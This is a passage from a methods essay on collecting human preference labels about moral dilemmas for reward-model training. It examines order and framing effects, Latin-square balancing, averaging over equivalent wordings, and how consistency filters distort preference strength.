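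Evidence from language models may be a poor guide here, partly because the effect of position varies so much between models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position strongly affects models with fewer than 32 billion parameters but has almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

### The sequence of scenarios

An earlier dilemma can affect a later judgment by changing what the annotator is thinking about. In the working model, this effect resembles a wording offset more than an order offset, because it can favor the advice to report a friend whichever position that advice is in, so balancing the order of the responses doesn't cancel it.

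*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators' judgments changed with the order in which they saw the items. An abstract from Destatis' *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) describes a design that can detect this effect. Researchers randomly grouped 3,000 tweets into ordered batches of 50, and 900 annotators each labeled one batch for hate speech and offensive language. If each tweet's position in its batch is random, a steady rise or fall in how often annotators apply these labels from the first position to the fiftieth is unlikely to come from the tweets themselves.

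The order of questions about a single item can also affect the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* describes earlier work in which annotators decided whether a tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. They labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the two questions came in one order and 39.3% when the order was reversed.

An annotator's comment in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) suggests one way that earlier items can affect later labels. After scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. Each annotator in that project read the texts in a different random order, so this effect, called carry-over, may have contributed to disagreement between them. When everyone reads the scenarios in the same order, carry-over pushes all the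 labels in the same direction, and the team can't distinguish it from a shared moral view. Giving each annotator a different order turns much of the carry-over into extra variation. More labels can reduce that variation, but a team that doesn't know its source may mistake it for a difference in values.

Some of the best evidence of order effects in judgments about moral dilemmas comes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they found order effects in professional philosophers and in two comparison groups. For a larger follow-up experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields.

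Everyone in the 2015 experiment judged two cases in which someone kills one person to save five from a runaway boxcar. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a track where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

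| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People rated diverting the boxcar on the good side of neutral when they read Switch first, and slightly on the bad side when they had just read about pushing or dropping someone. Their ratings of the other two cases changed less. Order also affected how many people gave Switch and Push the same rating: 24% did when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first.

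The first dilemma may change someone's answer to the second for a good reason, by bringing to mind a consideration that should count in both. But if the team wants to know what people think about a scenario in its own right, the answer shouldn't depend on which scenario came before it.

### A Latin square and its limits

With a small set of scenarios, the team can control their order with a Latin square, a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. Suppose there are four scenarios, W, X, Y and Z. The team randomly divides its annotators into four groups and gives each group one row.

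| | Simple square | Square balanced for neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | W, X, Y, Z | W, X, Z, Y |
| Group 2 | X, Y, Z, W | X, Y, W, Z |
| Group 3 | Y, Z, W, X | Y, Z, X, W |
| Group 4 | Z, W, X, Y | Z, W, Y, X |

In both squares, every scenario appears once in each position, so fatigue or practice affects all four equally if the groups are the same size. But in the simple square, X comes directly after W in three of the four groups. In the square balanced for neighbors, each scenario comes directly after each of the others exactly once. Sports tournament organizers face a similar problem, and *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (1997) reviews schedules that arrange home and away games and equalize carry-over between opponents.

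Even the second square doesn't remove carry-over. If every scenario had the same effect on whatever followed it, all four averages would move equally, and comparisons between scenarios would still be valid. Asymmetric carry-over, where W affects X more than X affects W, can bias those comparisons. Suppose that reading W immediately before X lowers the log-odds of one answer to X by 0.4, and that no other scenario has any effect. The average reduction across the four groups is 0.3 in the simple square and 0.1 in the balanced one. The 0.1 remains because no sequence raises the log-odds for X to offset it.

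Moral dilemmas appear to produce this asymmetry. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues from earlier research that order affects only judgments of actions people normally find acceptable, and only when a dilemma with an unacceptable action comes immediately before. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later results support a weaker version of this claim, since Push and Drop also moved, but by less than Switch. Their figures also show what balancing leaves behind. Among people who read each case first, Push was 2.3 points worse than Switch. Averaged over both orders, the difference was only 1.6 points. (The ratings of Switch include people who saw Drop instead of Push, so the comparison is approximate.)

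A Latin square also controls only for the immediately preceding scenario, whereas the Estonian annotator described the effect of several texts in a row. It becomes impractical when there are hundreds of scenarios and each annotator sees only some of them. The team can then give each annotator a separate random sequence and keep closely related dilemmas apart. Cattelan describes studies of animal contests that include a term for how many contests an animal has already fought, and a team could likewise add a term for the type of the preceding scenario.

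The first scenario in a session provides a useful check for carry-over because no other scenario precedes it. If answers to a type of dilemma differ between first and later positions, carry-over is a likely explanation, although fatigue or practice could have the same effect. With 50 scenarios per session, only 2% of labels come from the first position, so this check needs many annotators.

The team should assign response order independently of scenario order. Otherwise, a group that reads W before X might also be the group that sees the advice to report as the first response. With four groups from a Latin square, the team can split each group in half and reverse the response order for one half, which makes eight versions.

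### Whether expertise or reflection could replace design

Hiring experts in ethics or asking annotators to think harder may not prevent order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested both approaches in 2015. They told half of their participants to consider arguments on both sides and to imagine other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. The median response time on the first boxcar case doubled from 49 to 98 seconds, but the order effects did not become detectably smaller.

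The experiment found no difference between philosophers and other participants in how much order affected their ratings of each boxcar case, though it had at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small one. One analysis of how often people rated the two cases the same suggested slightly smaller order effects among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these problems were no less affected than the rest.

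Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. There were only 99 ethicists, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the researchers made many such comparisons, so these results don't show that ethicists are more easily swayed.

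The same participants also answered questions about a disaster in which they could save some people for certain or gamble on saving everyone. On the first such question, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, compared with 32% when they described how many would be saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%, so expertise did not clearly reduce the effect of wording either.

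The evidence is mixed on whether asking about general principles instead of cases avoids order effects. For example, the doctrine of double effect says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after reading Switch first and 46% after reading Push first. In 2015, the figures were 59% with Switch first and 62% with Push or Drop first, so the earlier result did not replicate.

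These experiments tested the order of scenarios, not the order of two responses, and participants rated one act at a time or chose between two policies. The results therefore don't show that an ethicist comparing chatbot answers would favor the one shown first, but they give a team no reason to expect that experts or longer deliberation would make balancing unnecessary. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how choices are presented, or training people with feedback, might work better. Balancing is also much cheaper than deliberation, because a tool can randomize the order at almost no cost, while doubling the time per judgment roughly doubles what the team pays for it.

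## Collecting judgments under several wordings

Multi-framing addresses wording by averaging judgments over several versions of a scenario. Balancing the order of responses leaves the effect of wording in place. If every annotator reads the plagiarism question in its fairness wording, the wording offset f affects every label, whichever response comes first. In language models, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that when training made a model's moral answers more stable under reordering, it also raised the share of answers that accepted the user's framing from 5.2% to 7.5%.

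### How much wording changes moral judgments

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one group or another had to die. Half of the participants read a version worded in terms of killing and half read one worded in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their answers. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, reports that in a runaway trolley dilemma much like the Switch case, people were more likely to approve of diverting the trolley when the choice was worded as saving the five workers rather than killing the one. Petrinovich and O'Neill also ran a second study that varied the order and context of the dilemmas. They caution that, across both studies, the effects were not always large and did not always appear.

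The best estimate of the typical size of the framing effect comes from *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options by their good outcomes in one version and by their bad outcomes in the other. In the most common scenario, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants compare a certain outcome with a gamble. One version describes the certain outcome as "200 people will be saved", and the other as "400 people will die".

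When each participant read only one version, the average effect was d = 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57. This d is a standardized mean difference (the gap between the two groups' average judgments divided by the standard deviation of the judgments), not the preference strength d in the working model. A common conversion multiplies the standardized difference by π/√3, or about 1.81, to get a difference in log-odds, assuming that the underlying judgments follow a logistic distribution. This gives a gap of 0.91 between the two versions, or wording offsets of about 0.45 and −0.45. On an evenly balanced question, 61% of people would choose an option under the wording that favors it and 39% under the other.

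The true average is probably smaller. Small experiments in the collection tended to report large effects, and many results fell at the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that weaker results often went unpublished. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with trim-and-fill, a procedure that adds hypothetical missing studies until the scatter of results is symmetrical. Adding 93 studies lowered the estimate to 0.22, or shares of 55% and 45% by the same conversion. The correction is rough, since small experiments can show larger effects for other reasons.

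Experiments that showed both versions to the same people gave a figure of 0.67, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.89. The calculation for these experiments divides by the standard deviation of each person's change between versions, so the two figures are on different scales. The difference between them therefore doesn't mean that wording has more influence on people who see both versions.

McDonald and colleagues also checked whether the effect depended on the scenario, the participants or the setting, using only the experiments with separate groups.

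| Comparison | Standardized differences | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Human lives at risk or not | 0.51 and 0.43 | No |
| Original disease problem or any other scenario | 0.55 and 0.46 | Yes |
| Students or other participants | 0.52 and 0.46 | No |
| Online or in person | 0.50 and 0.50 | No |

The online result is useful for labeling projects, which usually recruit annotators over the internet. But about 85% of the effects came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, and only 25 came from scenarios without a risk to human life. McDonald and colleagues also excluded studies that asked for a choice or a preference instead of a moral judgment, so a study of pairwise labels would probably not have qualified.

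Effects also varied widely between experiments, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 around the average of 0.50 after allowing for chance. A team therefore can't use the average as the offset for a question about plagiarism.

### The shortage of suitable data

Very few public datasets would let a team look up such an offset instead. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack framing variations. It also reports a survey with reworded prompts in which two of 15 people (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores.

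Psychology studies provide data on single judgments. Fisher (2020), in *Equivalence in risky-choice framing*, published responses from two online experiments on the disease problem. Each participant read one of four versions in one experiment (305 people) and one of three in the other (308 people). O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, used 15 moral scenarios and varied the question instead of the scenario, asking whether an act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". A later article, *It’s not right but it’s permitted*, describes the effects they found as small but possibly meaningful.

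The wording of the question can also affect preference labels. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question people answered when comparing examples of behavior. Their choices shifted slightly toward the way of judging that the new question was meant to encourage, although each condition had just nine people. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) cites an experiment in which people could pick the same vacation spot both when asked which one they preferred and when asked which one they would cancel, because its good and bad features gave them reasons for each choice. A labeling team could ask half of its annotators for the better response and half for the worse one, then reverse the second set of labels.

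None of these sources contains pairwise preferences between chatbot answers to moral questions, collected deliberately under several wordings. For now, a team that wants such data has to write the wordings itself.

### Writing the wordings

The work starts with a list of what may change between versions and what may not.

| May vary | Must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Valence: whether a fact appears as a gain or a loss | The facts, including who knows what |
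| Grammatical subject: who or what each sentence is about | The stakes: who could be harmed, how badly and how probably |
| Order in which the facts appear | The options open to the person asking |
| Emotive terms, if they add no new fact | The two responses the annotator compares |

The fairness and loyalty wordings used so far break these rules because they give annotators different facts. One includes the friend's trust in the user, and the other includes the fact that the rest of the students wrote their own essays. To fix them, the team first lists every fact that any version will contain, and each version must then include them all. Here the facts are that the user's close friend trusts the user, that her essay has ten paragraphs, that she copied two of them from a website without credit and wrote the other eight, and that the other students wrote their own essays.

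| Version | Text | Expected lean |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | "The other students in my class wrote their own essays. My close friend, who trusts me, cheated. She copied two of her ten paragraphs from a website without credit and wrote the rest. Should I report it?" | Toward reporting |
| Lenient | "My close friend trusts me. She wrote eight of the ten paragraphs in her essay and copied the rest from a website without credit. The other students in my class wrote their own essays. Should I report it?" | Toward talking to her |
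| Plain | "Two of the ten paragraphs in my close friend's essay come from a website without credit. She wrote the rest. She trusts me, and the other students in my class wrote their own essays. Should I report it?" | Unclear |

The strict and lenient versions form an opposed pair. Wherever one uses a feature that might favor reporting, such as opening with the honest students, the other does the reverse. Writing in pairs helps counter the writer's own views, since someone who thinks plagiarism is serious may write five versions that sound neutral to them but all lean toward reporting. Having people on both sides of the question write the versions also helps. The responses shouldn't borrow language from any one version, since advice that calls the friend a cheat will seem to fit the strict wording best.

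A small edit can change a scenario's moral content. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people rated 30 moral scenarios and near-copies that had a different meaning. In one scenario, a man cut off an elder's beard "to shame him", and the near-copy said "to shave him". Another scenario, about someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, had an average morality rating of 2.56, but the rating fell to −0.32 when the text said "before buying food for their children". Text-similarity software would probably accept both edits as rewordings.

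### Checking equivalence with independent readers

People who didn't write the versions should check them before any annotator sees them. Some readers can compare two versions side by side and mark any fact that appears in only one. This catches omissions, but it can miss what a reader infers from a single version. Other readers should therefore see just one version each and answer factual questions about it, such as whether the friend copied the paragraphs on purpose, whether she has probably done it before, and whether the other students would lose anything if nobody reported her.

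If the answers differ between versions, the wordings convey different facts, and the team can add the missing fact to every version. For example, readers of the strict version may more often assume that the friend copied deliberately, because it uses the word "cheated". The team could then state in all three versions that she knew the rules. If it doesn't, it should drop "cheated".

Checking whether two wordings affect readers differently can require a large sample. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) reports a basketball experiment in which two descriptions of the same player led readers to different assumptions about typical players, with a standardized difference of 0.36. A team would need about 120 readers per version to detect a difference of that size with 80% power. The versions may still differ in their effect even if ten readers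 of each give similar answers.

Respondents should also say how they interpret the question. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh (2021) reran experiments in which people judged statements such as that a bystander's death "counts against" pushing him in front of a train. In one of the original experiments, only 72% agreed. Dabbagh suspected that some participants had read the statement as saying that pushing was wrong overall. When he added measures to block that reading, agreement rose to about 90%, so the people who disagreed in the original version may have been rejecting that stronger claim.

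### Who reads which version

The team can give each annotator a single version of a scenario, or have the same annotator judge several versions.

If each annotator sees only one version, memory of an earlier answer can't affect the results, but even randomly assigned groups differ by chance. When annotators are evenly divided on a question and 100 of them see each version, the share choosing A typically differs between versions by about 7 percentage points even if wording has no effect. With ten annotators per version, the difference is about 22 points. A team can still average over versions with groups this small, but it can't measure the wording effect for a single scenario.

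Rotating the wordings across three groups of annotators keeps a group that happens to be harsher from affecting only the strict versions. One group reads the plagiarism scenario in its strict version, a second scenario in its lenient version and a third in its plain version. The other two groups read the same scenarios with the wordings rotated. Each annotator sees every scenario once and every type of wording equally often.

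As in the pilot, comparing separate groups shows only the average shift, not how many individuals the wording affected. Demaree-Cotton treats the gap between groups as the share of people whose judgment depends on the wording. If 90% call an act right under one version and 20% under the other, then the wording determines the judgment of 70%. McDonald and colleagues object that this obscures differences between people. A gap of 10 points could mean that the wording moved 10% of people in one direction, or 30% in one direction and 20% in the other. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise argue that comparing separate groups isn't enough to estimate accurately how much framing affects moral judgments. They tested four framing effects by showing the same people both versions.

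Repeating a scenario creates the same memory problem as in the pilot. The first version can also influence how annotators judge the second, because someone who has read that the friend cheated may still think of her as a cheat when reading the lenient version. The team should therefore randomize which version each annotator reads first. It can then compare the first judgments alone, since the other version can't have influenced them, and use the later ones to see who changed their mind. If the gap between versions is much smaller in the later judgments, memory is a likely cause.

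Showing the same annotator several versions of a scenario, like repeating pairs, suits a small subset of the dataset. For the rest, it is better to show each annotator only one version of a scenario.

### What averaging over wordings achieves

Suppose the preference strength for reporting is d = 0.3 and order has no influence. Let the wording offsets be 0.6 for the strict version, −0.2 for the lenient one and −0.1 for the plain one.

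| Version | Wording offset f | Log-odds of choosing A | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.6 | 0.9 | 71.1% |
| Lenient | −0.2 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Plain | −0.1 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| Average of the three | 0.1 | 0.4 | 59.5% |
| No wording effect | 0 | 0.3 | 57.4% |

A dataset that used only the strict version would overstate A's share by almost 14 points. Averaging across the wordings reduces the error to about 2 points. The plain version alone would have done nearly as well, but the team can't know that beforehand.

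The remaining error comes from the mean offset, which is (0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1)/3 = 0.1. When the offsets are modest, the average share is close to σ(d + mean offset), here 59.9%. The actual average is slightly lower because σ flattens toward 0 and 1, which also affected the average over the two orders.

Balancing the two orders makes the mean order offset zero by construction, but using several wordings doesn't guarantee that their mean offset is zero. The strict and lenient versions have offsets of opposite sign, but the strict version's is three times as large, so their mean is 0.2. If the lenient offset were −0.6, the pair would average 56.8%, close to the 57.4% expected without a wording effect.

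Adding wordings helps only if their offsets differ. Suppose the offsets of a writer's versions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4. The mean offset of three versions is typically 0.4/√3, or 0.23, away from zero, which shifts A's share by nearly 6 percentage points. With nine versions, the typical shift is about 3 points. Adding annotators without adding versions reduces neither shift. But if every version has an offset of 0.5, A's average share is 69.0% with either three versions or thirty.

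The team can't detect a lean shared by all the wordings from the labels, because a preference strength of 0.4 with offsets of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 predicts exactly the same choices as the values in the table. It can only estimate differences between wordings, such as A's log-odds being 0.8 higher under the strict version than under the lenient one. The team has to decide where zero lies when it chooses the wordings, which raises the question of whether any moral judgment is independent of wording.

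Averaging also has to carry through to training. Because a scalar reward model reads the prompt, it could learn a gap of 0.9 for the strict version and 0.1 for the lenient one from the raw labels, and so reproduce the wording effect. One solution is to calculate A's average share for the scenario, q, and use it as the training target for every version. If g is the gap between the scores of A and B, the penalty becomes

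−[q log σ(g) + (1 − q) log σ(−g)].

With q = 59.5%, the reward model learns a gap of 0.39, the log-odds of q, for every version. Alternatively, the team can attach each label to a randomly chosen version of the same scenario in the training file and record separately which version the annotator saw. Either method teaches the reward model to ignore the differences between these versions, but it may not ignore similar differences in prompts outside the training data.

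### When the choice of words carries information

Multi-framing assumes that the versions are equivalent. Sher and McKenzie argue for an information-leakage account of framing in *Framing effects and rationality*. On this account, two statements can be logically equivalent (each is true whenever the other is) and still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. For example, people are more likely to call a half-filled cup "half empty" if it was full before, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone drank from it.

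Bayes' theorem implies that if speakers use a phrase more often when some background condition holds, hearing the phrase makes that condition more likely. Suppose half of the friends in such questions copied deliberately and half by accident, and users write "cheated" in 60% of the deliberate cases and 20% of the accidental ones. For an annotator who reads "cheated", the chance of deliberate copying is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. Without the word, it is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. An annotator who recommends reporting the friend only when the question says "cheated" may therefore be reasoning well, and averaging the two judgments would treat that sensible inference as an error.

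Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences can produce a framing effect on their own. In the first of two experiments, with 414 students, some participants rated a basketball player's value to a college team. Ratings averaged 4.93 out of 10 among those who read that he made 40% of his shots and 3.42 among those who read that he missed 60%. Other participants read one of the two descriptions and only estimated a typical player's success rate. The "made" group estimated 42% and the "missed" group 49%, so the same player looked better by comparison in the "made" group.

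Each estimate then went to a new participant. These participants all read that the player made 40% of his shots and missed 60%, but their ratings averaged 5.50 when the estimate came from the "made" group and 4.46 when it came from the "missed" group. The standardized difference was 0.40, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary framing effect, though the gap between the two was not statistically significant. Inference can therefore produce a sizable framing effect, but the experiment doesn't show whether it accounts for the whole effect.

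The account has less support for the disease problem, which supplies most of the moral evidence. Sher and McKenzie themselves say that the role of information leakage is less clear when people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Some readers may also take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than the experimenter intended. *Exactly* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, tested a version of this objection, raised by the psychologist David Mandel, by making the numbers precise. The effect persisted. Simmons and Nelson, who wrote the post, also cite two years of classroom data from 250 students who read the word "exactly". Of these students, 63% chose to save 200 lives for sure and 25% chose to let 400 die for sure, compared with 72% and 22% originally. Precise numbers still can't rule out every inference that readers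 might draw from a speaker's decision to mention deaths or survivors.

McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to show case by case that the versions are not equivalent, and that framing effects still reveal unreliable judgment wherever the versions are equivalent. This is a fair defense of the general claim, but it doesn't help a labeling team decide whether a particular pair of wordings is equivalent. The team has to check each pair itself, and the reader check is a practical way to do that.

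Unlike an ordinary speaker, the designer of a labeling project can assign wordings at random. If a random draw decides whether an annotator reads "cheated", the word is equally likely to appear in deliberate and accidental cases, so it carries no information about which kind of case this is. The team can tell annotators that the same case appears in several wordings, but annotators may then look for the other versions or try to be consistent, and many will still picture a real user who chose those words.

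The trained chatbot will also meet real users, whose wording does carry information. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* makes the related point that violating a rational norm in an artificial laboratory task doesn't show that people will do badly in their natural environment. A reward model that has learned to ignore all differences in wording might ignore a user's hint that the copying was deliberate. To limit this risk, the team should also include pairs of scenarios that differ in a stated fact, such as whether the friend knew the rules, and should not average the judgments within those pairs.

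### Deciding which differences are morally irrelevant

Demaree-Cotton argues that wording is as irrelevant to the morality of an act as the accent in which someone describes it. If only the words differ, a person who thinks it wrong to divert the trolley in the "kill" version is committed to thinking it wrong in the "save" version. The hard part for a designer is telling when a change in wording also adds a fact or a moral claim.

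If readers of two versions infer different facts, the designer states those facts in both and measures again. If the gap in judgments disappears, the inferred facts explain it and no further check is needed. If it remains, the designer can show a few annotators both versions, explain that they describe the same case, and ask whether they would defend different answers. Annotators may dismiss the difference, for example by saying that sentence order shouldn't matter, or they may point to something in the text as a reason for it, which the designer must then assess.

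In other cases, whether two wordings are equivalent depends on a moral question. Suppose a version asks, "Should I betray her trust by reporting it?" Someone who thinks friendship creates duties of its own would say that "betray" accurately names a wrong that reporting would involve, while someone who thinks a friend has no claim to silence about cheating would say that the word presupposes reporting is wrong. Independent readers could therefore agree on every fact in the scenario and still disagree about whether this version is equivalent to the others. The word "cheated" in the strict version raises the same problem, but it favors reporting.

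Measurement can't settle whether a phrase like "betray her trust" is only a change of wording, because people disagree about what counts as a moral reason. The designer can leave such phrases out, but the scenario will then be unlike what real users write. If the designer keeps them, each should have a counterpart in the opposed version, so that "betray her trust" in one is matched by "cover up her cheating" in the other. The two may not cancel exactly, and the team can't tell from the data whether they do. The dataset's documentation should therefore list the wordings, explain why the team treated each change as irrelevant, and record any objections from reviewers who take different sides on the underlying question.

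## Deciding which inconsistent judgments to discard

When a team collects judgments on the same scenario in several orders and wordings, some will conflict. For example, an annotator may prefer the response that advises reporting a friend when it comes first, but the one that advises talking to her when the responses swap places. A consistency filter discards such judgments before training, on the theory that an answer that changes with order or wording doesn't express a real preference. But people also change many answers by chance, so the filter also removes answers that neither order nor wording affected, and removes more of these on hard questions than on easy ones.

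### What each rule tests

| Rule | What the team compares | What the rule removes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a pair only if both orders agree | One person's answers in two orders | Order effects and chance changes |
| Keep a scenario only if all wordings agree | One person's answers to several wordings | Wording effects and chance changes |
| Drop annotators with high flip rates | One person's answers to many repeated pairs | Careless people, and people with weak preferences |
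| Drop pairs on which annotators disagree | Different people's answers to one pair | Careless answers and real disagreement |
| Keep only strong stated preferences | The rating on a single answer | Close calls, and people who avoid the ends of the scale |

The rules about orders, wordings and flip rates test whether one person is consistent. Dropping disputed pairs removes disagreement between people, even if each person would give the same answer every time. A strong stated preference is not evidence that a person is consistent or that others agree, although people may repeat strong choices more often.

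The rules about orders and wordings test one person's consistency only if the same person gives all the answers. Suppose 53% of annotators usually choose A, 47% usually choose B, everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and order has no influence. These figures are similar to those for the most divided pair in the kidney study. If one person judges both orders, the answers agree 76% of the time, and 53% of the kept labels favor A. If a different person judges each order, the answers agree only 50% of the time. Most of the additional discarded answers come from people who hold stable but opposite views.

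### What the two-order filter does to a preference

Suppose one annotator judges a pair in both orders, and the team keeps the pair only if the annotator chooses the same response both times. As before, p1 is the probability of choosing A when it comes first and p2 the probability when it comes second. If the two answers are independent, the annotator chooses A twice with probability p1p2 and B twice with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2). The odds of A among the kept labels are therefore

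p1p2 / [(1 − p1)(1 − p2)] = e^(d+δ) × e^(d−δ) = e^(2d).

The filter's main advantage is that the order offset δ cancels. But the filter also doubles the log-odds from d to 2d, so the preference looks twice as strong as it is. The table shows the result when δ = 0.4.

| Preference strength d | Pairs kept | Kept labels favoring A | True share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 73% | 62% |
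| 1 | 59% | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 78% | 98% | 88% |

The doubling does not depend on order effects. With d = 0.5 and δ = 0, the filter still discards 47% of the pairs, and 73% of the rest favor A. The filter keeps a pair only when the same side wins both times, which helps the stronger side.

If every gap between scores doubled, the reward model would still rank responses in the same order. But if a team filters the moral questions and not the questions about writing style, moral preferences will look twice as strong relative to the others. The team can correct for this by doubling the score difference in the training penalty for filtered pairs, which becomes −log σ(2(r_chosen − r_rejected)), so that the reward model learns a gap of d. This correction assumes that the two judgments of each pair are independent. If annotators remember and repeat their earlier answer on half of the pairs, 76% of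 the pairs with d = 0.5 and δ = 0.4 survive and 66% of those favor A, so the correction, which halves the log-odds, would make the preference look too weak.

No such correction restores the close calls that the filter discards. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of pairs at d = 0 and d = 2, the close calls make up only 38% of what the filter keeps. The filter also underrepresents annotators who have no preference. If half of the annotators have no preference about plagiarism and the other half lean clearly toward reporting, with d = 2, the second group supplies 62% of the pairs that remain. A filtered dataset therefore contains too little evidence about the questions on which people are torn, and a test set filtered in the same way will make the reward model look more accurate on those questions than it is.

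The discarded pairs are still useful for measuring the order effect, and a team that deletes them loses its most direct evidence of it. In each of these pairs, the annotator chose the first slot both times or the second slot both times. The odds that it was the first slot are e^(2δ), whatever the value of d. With δ = 0.4, 69% of the conflicts favor the first slot.

### Requiring agreement across wordings

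Each additional wording strengthens the apparent preference further. If one annotator answers k versions of a scenario independently, with wording offsets f1 to fk and no order effect, the log-odds of A among scenarios with k matching answers are

kd + (f1 + f2 + … + fk).

Unlike the order offsets, the wording offsets cancel only if they add up to zero. In the earlier plagiarism example, d was 0.3 and the strict, lenient and plain versions had offsets of 0.6, −0.2 and −0.1. The log-odds after filtering are 3d plus the sum of the offsets, or 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Filtering keeps only 27% of the answer sets, and 77% of those favor reporting, compared with a true share of 57%. Averaging the three versions gave 59.5%.

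If all the wordings favor the same response, they can reverse the result. Suppose people slightly prefer talking to the friend, so that d = −0.2 and 45% would choose reporting if wording had no influence. If all three versions have an offset of 0.5 toward reporting, 57% choose reporting under each version, but 71% of the answers that pass the filter favor it. The dataset's documentation could accurately describe every label as stable across three wordings, even though most of the labels favor the wrong response.

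Dividing the filtered log-odds by three gives d plus the mean offset. Averaging over the wordings estimates approximately the same quantity without discarding any labels. Agreement across wordings is therefore more useful as a diagnostic than as a condition for keeping a label. If a scenario's labels often disagree across wordings, it may need better wordings, or the question may be hard.

### Dropping unreliable annotators

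A filter on annotators keeps every answer from those who pass, including conflicting ones, so it doesn't double the preference strength. But it favors people who received easy pairs, because flip rates are lower on those. The team should therefore compare annotators on the same repeated pairs or adjust for the difficulty of each annotator's pairs.

A filter that uses only unchanged repeats will rate someone who always clicks the left response as perfectly consistent, even though that person's judgment flips on every exchanged repeat.

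Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to catch extreme cases but not to distinguish between ordinary annotators. Suppose a team gives everyone 20 repeats and excludes anyone who flips more than six times. Someone whose true flip rate is 20% has about a 9% chance of being excluded, while someone whose true rate is 40% has a 25% chance of passing. One way they suggest choosing the cutoff is to measure how much attentive people vary on items with an obvious answer. On contested moral pairs, that cutoff would exclude people who flip because the questions are hard.

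Another check is whether a worker's probabilities for the two sides of a comparison add up to 100%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, asked workers for the percentage chance that system X was better than system Y, and separately for the chance that Y was better than X. They excluded anyone whose answers added up to more than 110, allowing 10 points for imprecise estimates.

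They applied the check to images from the generator DALL-E. One system received the original text prompts and the other received the same prompts with the words scrambled. Each worker compared the two systems four times under different names, and they excluded anyone who failed even once. After they also removed non-native English speakers and repeat participants, 29 of the 60 workers remained. These workers expressed stronger preferences, and their paired answers came closer to adding up to 100.

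Symmetry improves partly because the rule removes people for asymmetry. The stronger preferences are harder to interpret. In this experiment the original prompts should produce better images, so a stronger preference for them plausibly reflects better judgment, but a moral question has no such answer to check against. The rule also becomes stricter as people make more comparisons. Someone with an independent 15% chance of failing each of four comparisons has only a 52% chance of passing them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky omitted the symmetry check in a separate experiment on stories written by people and versions of GPT-3, and the probability estimates of 90 workers still matched all five preferences the researchers expected.

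### Filtering harm ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on filtering human data for alignment. They reanalyzed two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Neither analysis used pairwise labels. The team looked for similar prompts that the same person had scored and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

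| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs of scores | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Rate for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM rate is uncertain. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold classifies 54.9% of 43,933 pairs as inconsistent, much closer to the median annotator's rate. Also, in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the person scored two different responses, so the different scores may have been justified.

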